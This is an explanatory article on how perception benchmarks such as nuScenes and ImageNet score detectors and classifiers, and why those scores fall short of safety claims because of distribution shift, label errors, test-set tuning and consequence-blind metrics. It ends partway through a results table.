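# Benchmark scores, operating performance and the safety of perception systems

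## What perception benchmarks measure and what safety requires

A perception system consists of sensors and the software that turns their data into a description of the surroundings or of an image's content. In an automated car, the description is a list of nearby road users, each with a position, a size and a speed. In a hospital, it may be the outline of a suspected tumour on a scan. Most of this software uses machine learning. Engineers train it on labelled examples because nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

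Researchers compare perception systems on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of sensor recordings, reference labels for them (the ground truth, usually made by people), and a formula that turns the differences between labels and outputs into a score. Detection scores are relevant to safety, since a car that cannot detect pedestrians will not be safe. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a well-known driving score, the nuScenes Detection Score, with the comment that it "directly supports 'Safety'" by quantifying how well a system detects objects. But inferring that a car is safer because its score is higher requires several assumptions that cannot be checked using the score alone.

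### From a sensor frame to the brakes

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of the same name, recorded by test cars that carry six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distance. The lidar turns 20 times per second and returns up to 1.4 million points per second, so one turn yields at most 70,000 points, each marking a spot where the laser met a surface. Each camera adds twelve images per second, and a perception system must still identify the objects in all this data.

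The detection stage receives the points and images and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class ("pedestrian"), a centre, a width, length and height, a heading, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Under the nuScenes rules, each box must also have a velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing, and the detector may use the last half-second of data.

The tracking stage receives the boxes from successive frames and links those that probably belong to the same object. This gives each object an identity and a history, which make the speed estimate steadier and can keep the object in the output when the detector misses it in a frame. The output is a list of tracked objects, often called a world model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the boundary of the perception system and sorts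 the errors in it into errors of state (a speed that is too low), existence (a road user who is missing) and classification (a pedestrian listed as a cyclist).

In this modular design, the planner works from the list rather than the images. It predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, the one carrying the perception system. The braking and steering systems then follow that path, within the physical limits of the brakes and the limits that software places on them.

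A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that detecting a person is not enough to avoid hitting her. An Uber test car travelling at 45 mph struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away at that speed, and tracked her until the crash. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Streetsblog SF's *Report: Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes a passage from the investigation saying that the system could not predict her path because it changed her classification several times. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the situation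 exceeded the design specifications for the automated braking response.

The system's list therefore included an object in about the right place for more than five seconds. A test that measured only whether the system had detected something there would have recorded a success.

### How a benchmark scores a detector

Scoring begins by deciding which reported box matches which labelled object. One common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the area or volume that they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. On KITTI, an older driving benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, a reported box must reach an IoU of 0.7 to match a car and 0.5 to match a pedestrian. *CenterNet3D* (2020) uses these thresholds for its results. Caesar and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground, and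 they score every detector at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

The choice of matching rule can decide whether a detection counts as a success. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide and the detector reports a box of the right size but shifted sideways by a distance d. The IoU is then (0.6 − d)/(0.6 + d), which drops below 0.5 once d exceeds 20 centimetres. Under KITTI's rule that detection is a failure. Under the 2-metre rule a box 1.9 metres off is a success, although 1.9 metres can separate a person on the kerb from a person in the lane. Caesar and colleagues reasonably chose centre distance because camera-based detectors estimate distance poorly. With overlap matching, those detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles and so could not be ranked. On bicycles, the switch to centre distance moved a camera-based detector ahead of both lidar-based ones.

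Either rule can also penalise a harmless error. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a long truck. The reported box is too short and its centre is too far back, so the match fails, even though the detector has found the part that the car behind must avoid.

Matching sorts everything into three groups. A true positive is a reported object that matches a label. A false positive is a reported object that matches none, and a false negative is a labelled object that the detector missed. There are no true negatives to count, as Hoss points out, because a list of objects represents empty road only by leaving it out. Two ratios follow:

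- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. A strict confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) combines the results over all thresholds, and Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, set out the calculation. Take a scene with four labelled objects and five detections, ranked from most to least confident, which turn out right, right, wrong, right, wrong:

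| Rank | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The all-points method assigns to each level of recall the best precision available at that level or a higher one. Here, that precision is 1 for recall up to 0.5, 0.75 for recall above 0.5 and up to 0.75, and 0 beyond that, because the detector never finds the fourth object. The area under this step curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6875. Some benchmarks instead average the precision at fixed levels of recall, which gives 0.682 with 11 points and 0.691 with 101 for the same five detections.

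AP is higher when a detector ranks its correct detections above its wrong ones. If the two wrong detections had ranked first, the same boxes would have scored 0.45 instead of 0.6875. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a car on the road runs at the threshold its engineers chose. If they cut the list after rank 2, the planner receives half the real objects and no false ones. If they cut it after rank 4, it receives three of the four real objects and one false one. AP is 0.6875 in both cases. It is also the same whether the fourth object was a parked van or a child, a difference that consequence-weighted metrics try to account for.

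Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes. In nuScenes it runs over ten classes and four distance thresholds, so it averages forty AP values with equal weight, and a gain on traffic cones counts as much as an equal gain on pedestrians. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, which uses lidar, with MonoDIS, which uses single camera images:

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
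|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| AP, cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| AP, pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| AP, bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| AP, traffic cones | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Mean velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

Two detectors with nearly the same mAP differ by more than 20 points on pedestrians, and one of them hardly detects bicycles. Both date from 2019, and newer detectors score far higher, but mAP is still an average over object classes, so detectors with similar scores can still differ this much on individual classes.

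The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds information about the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five errors, each averaged over the classes: position in metres, size as one minus the IoU of the aligned boxes, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes as the share that is wrong. The formula is

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

with the sum over the five errors. For PointPillars the mAP part is 5 × 0.305 = 1.525, the five errors contribute 3.00, and a tenth of the total is 0.4525, which agrees with the published 45.3% up to rounding. The min(1, error) term puts a ceiling on each error. MonoDIS's velocity error of 1.55 m/s earns zero points, and an error of 15 m/s would earn zero as well, though a planner would have a much harder time with the latter. All five errors come only from detections within 2 metres of a labelled object, so an object that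 the detector missed has no position error and no velocity error. It lowers the mAP half and nothing else.

Detection scores also leave out timing. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has about 40 labelled frames. A detector that misses a pedestrian in four scattered frames has the same recall as one that misses her in four consecutive frames. Four consecutive frames span about two seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres. Caesar and colleagues added a metric for the longest gap in an object's track to their separate tracking task, but NDS does not include it.

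### What benchmarks do well

All of these scores come from open-loop evaluation, in which the evaluator runs the software on recorded data and scores its outputs. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a nuScenes recording, the next frame is still the same. In closed-loop evaluation, the outputs control a real or simulated vehicle, so an error changes what the system encounters next.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing detectors because the frames and labels are identical for everyone, a rerun takes little more than computing time, and a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant. When Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars one, five and then ten lidar sweeps as input, its velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.34 to 0.30 m/s and its mAP rose from 21.9% to 27.7% to 28.8%. Isolating that effect in traffic would take an enormous amount of driving, because no two drives are alike.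 Newer work can also be compared with older work, since *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still reports results under the same protocol. A developer choosing which of two detectors to work on next has good reason to look at a benchmark first.

### What a safety claim is about

Safety engineers define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, such as a planner treating a lane as empty while someone is standing in it. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Both hazard and risk depend on where and how people use the vehicle, as well as on the detector.

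Manufacturers state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to a note by the law firm Sidley on the draft UN regulation for automated driving, this description must cover geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. In the session record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A benchmark result can supply only part of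 the evidence for a safety case.

An ODD sets limits and leaves frequencies open. Two fleets may both have approval for rain at night, while one of them drives in it every evening and the other twice a year. The operational profile supplies what is missing, namely the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, take this notion from software engineering and use it to define the probability of misclassification per input (pmi):

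pmi = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

The integral is over all possible inputs x. I(x) is 1 if the system misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x under the operational profile. The pmi is thus the probability that the system misclassifies the next input it receives in real use.

A hypothetical example shows why Op(x) matters. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time images, and 10% of its operational inputs are night-time images. Its pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. The same classifier would have an expected error rate of 0.0105 on a test set with equal numbers of day and night images, and 0.001 on one with no night images. Ordinary test accuracy estimates one minus the pmi only if the testers drew the test set from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues note that this condition often fails because developers collect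 balanced data so that the model learns every category well. Their calculation also treats successive inputs as independent, but video frames a fraction of a second apart are not.

The pmi suits a classifier that gives one answer per image. Labelled frames in nuScenes contain an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, so applying the pmi to a detector first requires a definition of a "wrong" frame. The pmi also weights all errors equally. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier, for which mistaking red for green is dangerous but the reverse mostly causes delay.

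The dimension of an input x is the number of values needed to specify it. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so it is a point in a space with 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 dimensions. One set of images from the six nuScenes cameras, at 1600 by 900 pixels each, has about 26 million dimensions, excluding lidar data. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on inputs with two dimensions, where they can divide the whole space into 250 × 250 cells and estimate the error rate in each. Each further dimension, divided as finely, would multiply the number of cells by 250. Nobody can write down Op(x) for camera images, so engineers can only sample from it by recording what the vehicles encounter.

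### The four premises between score and safety

To argue from a benchmark score to the safety of a vehicle in use, one needs all four of the following.

1. The data represent use. Caesar and colleagues picked their 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving because the scenes were "interesting": busy intersections, jaywalkers, construction sites, rare vehicles. That makes for a demanding test, but the mixture does not match the frequencies on any particular route, so an error rate on it is not a pmi.

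2. The score counts the errors that matter. Hoss remarks that it is typically unclear which false positives and false negatives lead to a failure of the vehicle. Some errors never enter the score at all: in nuScenes the evaluation leaves out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, even if a person could make them out in the camera image.

3. The rest of the system responds as assumed. The same half-second miss may be harmless with a tracker that bridges the gap and a planner that keeps its distance, and dangerous with a planner that accelerates as soon as the lane looks clear. In Tempe the path prediction and the braking design decided the outcome, and a detection score covers neither.

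4. The evidence suffices for the failure rate claimed. The nuScenes validation set holds roughly 122,000 scored objects in 6,019 labelled frames, which sounds like a great deal. It comes from 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving. Someone who claims fewer than one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours cannot rest the claim on 50 minutes, even if the detector made no mistake in any of them.

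## How test data differ from the conditions of use

A test set of genuine, correctly labelled recordings can still give the wrong error rate for a particular fleet. The usual cause is distribution shift, in which the inputs in use follow a different probability distribution from those used in training or testing. Familiar conditions may become more frequent, or the inputs may come from weather, cameras or hospitals that the test set lacks. Wrong labels and years of tuning to one test set can also distort a score, even if the conditions match.

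### A different mix of conditions

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. On a test set with 10% night frames, it misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a fleet that drives half its time at night, the same detector misses 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

Reweighting estimates the error rate in use by weighting the error rate for each condition by that condition's share of use. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) liken it to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease. The results of the two trials are comparable only after researchers match the ages of the new patients to those of the patients in the original trial.

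Reweighting takes little effort, but it is easy to get wrong. The weights should be each condition's share of pedestrians rather than of hours or frames. If a night frame in the example holds half as many pedestrians as a day frame, only a third of the fleet's pedestrians appear at night, and the miss rate is 8% instead of 11%. The miss rate within each condition must also be the same in the test and in use. "Night" includes both lit shopping streets and unlit country roads, and a miss rate measured on lit streets may be badly wrong for unlit roads.

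It isn't always obvious which conditions are hardest. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports how often a sign-detection pipeline missed traffic signs in more than 2,500 hours of driving. The miss ratio was 0.67% by day and 0.17% at night. It was lower in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%), and highest on highways (1.16%). For this pipeline, a move from towns to highways would matter more than a move from day to night. The night figure may be too low, though, because the people who checked the results also found distant signs harder to make out in the dark, and a sign that nobody noticed could not be counted as missed. The paper therefore treats 0.17% as a lower bound.

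### Conditions with no test data

Reweighting cannot account for a condition that the test set lacks, because the test provides no miss rate for that condition. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in every tested condition, and 5% of the pedestrians it encounters in use appear in snow, which the test set does not contain. Its overall miss rate in use could be anywhere from 0.095%, if it misses no pedestrians in snow, to 5.095%, if it misses all of them. Only data from snow or an assumption about snow can narrow this range.

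In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. In the table, mAP50 is mAP with an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

| Detector | mAP50, clear day | mAP50, night | Recall for people, clear day | Recall for people, night |
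|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 31.7% | 55% | 36% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 31.6% | 54% | 32% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 25.6% | 45% | 25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 27.8% | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 27.9% | 10.4% | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m's precision for people was 75% by day and 74% at night, so its detections were correct about equally often. At night, however, it detected a far smaller share of the people present.

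These numbers probably overstate what darkness would do to a commercial system, since a manufacturer would train on night images. The day and night images also come from different datasets, so the camera and the places may have changed along with the light. However, the fog images come from the same dataset as the night images, and in fog no detector lost more than 3% of its daytime mAP50, which suggests that the change of dataset alone had little effect. A bigger problem is that buses and trucks count for half of the night average, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 45%. Cars and people are much more numerous, so the falls in YOLO11m's average precision for them, 22% and 35%, are more reliable than the 54% fall in its overall score.

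*DarkDriving* (2026) presents 9,538 pairs of aligned images from a closed test field at Chang'an University. One image in each pair was taken by day and the other at night, so a difference in error rate between them is much easier to attribute to lighting. But the test field has its own mix of scenes, so the error rate measured there would still not be that of a fleet in a city.

### New sites and new sensors

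A hospital that buys an image classifier may use a different scanner or staining method from the hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of such differences using Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumour. They trained many models on patches from some of the hospitals, then tested them on patches from a hospital not in the training data.

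Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance level for a yes-or-no question) to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

Training can produce many different models with the same test score, and a developer cannot tell from that score which of them will work elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. They found that models with equal test scores performed differently under stress tests, which use data unlike the ordinary test set. In 2018, Zech and colleagues had tested pneumonia classifiers for chest X-rays across hospital systems and often found lower accuracy at hospitals outside the training data. A high score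 from the developer's own hospitals, even if measured honestly, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work at a buyer's hospital. Field studies in working clinics also reveal complications that no set of stored images contains.

These are older models, and training on images from across the web has since changed what counts as unfamiliar. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore presents a shifted test set specifically for web-scale vision models. The problem still occurs in newer systems. *OODBench* (2026) tested large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and all scored significantly lower on its hard shifted images than on ordinary ones.

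### Wrong labels

If 1% of the objects labelled as pedestrians in a test set are lampposts, a perfect detector will have a measured miss rate of 1%. Such a test cannot support a claim of a 0.01% miss rate until someone has checked the labels behind the apparent misses. Missing labels favour the detector, because a pedestrian overlooked by both the annotator and the detector is not counted as a miss.

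Researchers have studied label errors most closely in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, with the option of consulting suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects of several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any of the classes.

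The new labels changed some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed close to 91.3%. Part of the gain comes from a more generous scoring rule, under which an answer is now correct if it names any of the labelled objects. The ranking of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues compared also changed, with DINOv3 falling from fifth place to seventh.

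Label errors matter most among the images that models get wrong, which a safety analyst would look at first. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over one set of images. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind of failure that a builder of hard test sets hopes to find.

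A team that builds a "hard cases" test set from its detector's failures may therefore end up collecting its annotators' mistakes. Human review can prevent this. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. *OODBench* also used models to sort its images, so label errors could account for some of the measured drop.

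### Tuning to one test set

Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best. If they do this for years on the same test images, the scores may rise because the models suit those particular images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet. The 10,000 new photographs were uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same period as the originals. The researchers repeated the original selection procedure, in which workers on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk look at a grid of 48 images and select those that show a given class. They did much the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes.

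Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts. Here D and D′ are the distributions from which the two sets come, and L is the error rate:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

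The first bracket is the effect of tuning to S, the second is the effect of a change in distribution, and the third is random sampling error. With 10,000 images, the third is about one percentage point at most, with 95% confidence. If the first were large, later models, which came after more years of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 set to 1.7. This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, but it does not rule out tuning that makes every model's score drop by the same amount on the new images.

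That leaves the change in distribution, and even very small changes affected accuracy. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr images and checked the labels in all three by hand. The versions differed in how many workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third.

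Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the 11.8-point drop to noise in that measure of agreement. They compare the effect to flipping rigged coins that always land heads and fair coins ten times each, then keeping only the fair coins that show ten heads. The two groups have identical records, but the fair coins are still fair. Similarly, because only about ten workers judged each Flickr image, some difficult images passed for easy ones by luck. After asking 40 workers per image and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop. Their correction applies to any matching by noisy measurements, so a developer who uses unreliable weather tags to match a test set to a fleet could make the same mistake.

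Test images can also leak into the training data. *FineVision* (2025), which presents a training dataset for vision-language models, found that 2.15% to 3.05% of the images in the datasets it used for comparison also appear in common benchmarks. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy protects against leaks and tuning, but secret test data can still differ from the conditions of use as much as public data.

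### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A score can refer to the images in the test set or to some larger population, and reports often don't specify which. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark".

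Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, and chance enters only because a model may answer the same item differently on another try. For generalized accuracy, the items are also a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy for this reason. It notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each item and an ability for each model, and give narrower intervals if their extra assumptions hold.

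AI 800-3 tests 22 large language models on three text benchmarks, so it provides no numbers for perception, but its distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy still applies. For nuScenes, benchmark accuracy would describe a detector's performance on the 150 validation scenes, and generalized accuracy its performance on other 20-second scenes that Caesar and colleagues might have picked by the same criteria. Neither measures how well the detector would perform on a bus route in Oslo in January. The "similar items" in generalized accuracy are similar to the benchmark, and a narrow confidence interval doesn't show how similar the benchmark is to the route. NIST lists a separate report from March 2026, with several of the same authors, on monitoring AI systems in real-world settings after deployment.

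### Rankings often survive a shift

Developers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, though, and the absolute numbers may not matter for that purpose. The best evidence for this comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. For ImageNet and its re-collected version, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance among 219 models. For satellite images from later years than the training images, the figure was 98.4%.

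The lines are straight only after a change of scale, which replaces each accuracy α by Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model of why. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test set is

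α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the new scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for every test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other:

Φ⁻¹(α_new) = u × Φ⁻¹(α_old) + v

A classifier with more skill comes out ahead on both sets. But u and v depend on how difficult the new images are, and a developer who has no data from the new conditions doesn't know that. A hypothetical example with u = 1 shows how much is left open:

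| | Old test set | New conditions, v = −0.5 | New conditions, v = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98% | 94% | 71% |
| Classifier B | 95% | 87% | 56% |

Classifier A is more accurate every time, so the old test set is a good basis for choosing a classifier. But it doesn't show whether A will be wrong 6% or 29% of the time, and the decision whether to put A on the road depends on that error rate. Mahin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the detectors they tested. From clear days to night, only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8n swapped places in the ranking, but every detector lost at least half of its mAP50.

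Once someone has measured several models in the new conditions, a line can be used to predict the absolute rates of other models there. This requires labelled data from those conditions, and the linear relation must exist. It did not exist for the tissue images from a new hospital, and when Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variance. Their mathematical analysis suggests one reason why some shifts preserve rankings and others don't. In a simplified setting, they prove that the linear relation holds nearly exactly if the data move in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, because such a direction is almost unrelated to what any given classifier relies on. A change of stain or camera need not be random in this sense, since a change of colour directly affects a classifier that has learned to use colour.

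In some cases, models that score better on test data do worse under other conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which each digit's colour usually matched its label. When few labels in the data were wrong, models that did better on ordinary test data also did better on data where colour was a less reliable guide to the label. When many labels were wrong, the models with the best ordinary test scores did worst on the data where colour was less reliable. The same reversal appeared with satellite images, where it went away when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

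## Weighting perception errors by their consequences

Even when the test data match the conditions of use, mAP and NDS depend mostly on how many errors a detector makes and very little on how each error would affect the vehicle. Every missed object lowers recall by the same amount. If a scene contains 20 cars and the detector misses one, recall is 95%, whether the missed car is parked 50 metres away in the next lane or standing 10 metres ahead in the ego lane. Average precision doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

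The same problem affects false positives, or phantom objects. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports a phantom directly in front of the ego vehicle gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports a phantom 30 metres behind it. They also deleted five vehicles per scene from the correct list of objects, varying how near or fast those vehicles were between trials. NDS stayed roughly the same across trials.

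A simple remedy is to weight objects by distance. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, tested a pedestrian-recognition network on simulated images of 1,196 pedestrians 2 to 120 metres away. The overlap between the network's output and the true outlines fell roughly linearly with distance. They argue that a detector may be allowed to miss some distant pedestrians if it finds all those who matter for safety, and they use distance as a stand-in for better measures of threat. Distance alone is crude because it ignores speed. A stationary car 30 metres ahead may require hard braking, while one moving at the ego vehicle's speed requires none.

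Researchers have developed three more informative approaches, which need different inputs:

| Approach | What it estimates | Inputs besides the true and reported objects |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effort | How hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer | Speeds, accelerations, a reaction time, limits on braking and steering |
| Box geometry | Whether the reported box covers the near side of the object | The ego vehicle's position |
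| Planner response | How much the error changes the planned path | A map, two seconds of detections, a trained planner |

### Braking and steering effort

Suppose a car approaches an object at closing speed v, and the distance between them is R. During the reaction time t the car doesn't brake, and the gap shrinks by v·t. The car then brakes at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to bring the closing speed down to zero, and the average closing speed in that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2a). The car just avoids a collision if the two distances add up to R, which gives

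a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop before a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, and at 2.0 m/s² if the obstacle is 60 metres away. If the obstacle is closer than about 16 metres, the car would need to brake at more than 10 m/s², roughly the limit for emergency braking on a good surface.

Engineers often use time to collision (TTC) instead, which is R divided by v. But TTC can be the same for situations that require very different braking. An obstacle 60 metres away approached at 15 m/s and one 120 metres away approached at 30 m/s both have a TTC of 4 seconds, but the braking demand is 2.0 m/s² in the slower case and 4.1 m/s² in the faster one.

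*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the braking demand to score misses and phantoms separately. Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest braking demand in any frame in which the detector misses the object. For missed objects, the calculation also includes the object's own acceleration, because a car ahead that is braking leaves less room. If that acceleration is zero, the calculation reduces to the formula above.

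False Speed Reduction (FSR) measures the unnecessary braking that a phantom would cause. It is the phantom's duration multiplied by the average braking demand, in metres per second. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom lasted for 24 frames at half-second intervals and required an average of 1.46 m/s², which gives an FSR of 12 × 1.46 = 17.5 m/s. Another phantom in the scene required 6.4 m/s² but lasted for only three frames, and its FSR was 9.5 m/s. Ranking the first phantom as worse makes sense if the concern is lost speed, but less so if it is rear-end collisions, because a driver behind may cope better with twelve seconds of mild braking than with a second and a half of hard braking.

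FSR also does not measure how much speed a real car would lose. Its highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. FSR can get this high because it uses the recorded car's speed in every frame, as if the car had never braked for the phantom. Kaul and colleagues also average the braking demand only over frames that require braking, then multiply that average by the phantom's whole duration. A 20-second phantom that requires hard braking in one frame and none in the others therefore scores as if it had required hard braking for all 20 seconds.

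Drivers can also steer around an obstacle, so the paper includes a third metric, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA). Two cars that are each 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with a margin of half a metre. If the obstacle's centre is already 0.7 metres to one side, the ego vehicle must move another 1.6 metres sideways. Moving a distance y in a time T requires an acceleration of 2y/T², which is about 0.5 m/s² for 1.6 metres in 2.5 seconds.

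In the scene with the two phantoms, the detector also missed a car ahead, about 0.7 metres off centre, for 38 frames. The MDR reached the cap of 10 m/s², but the LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough to avoid the car. That would only be safe if the next lane were free, which LEA doesn't account for.

### Results on two driving datasets

Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three perception pipelines on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with ten labelled frames per second. AB3DMOT is a tracker that they ran on the output of a lidar detector, CenterPoint uses lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. They grouped errors into tracks, so a car that goes undetected for ten frames counts once. A miss is critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s², and a phantom is critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s. The results for cars on nuScenes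 were:

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Critical misses | 696 | 764 | 919 |
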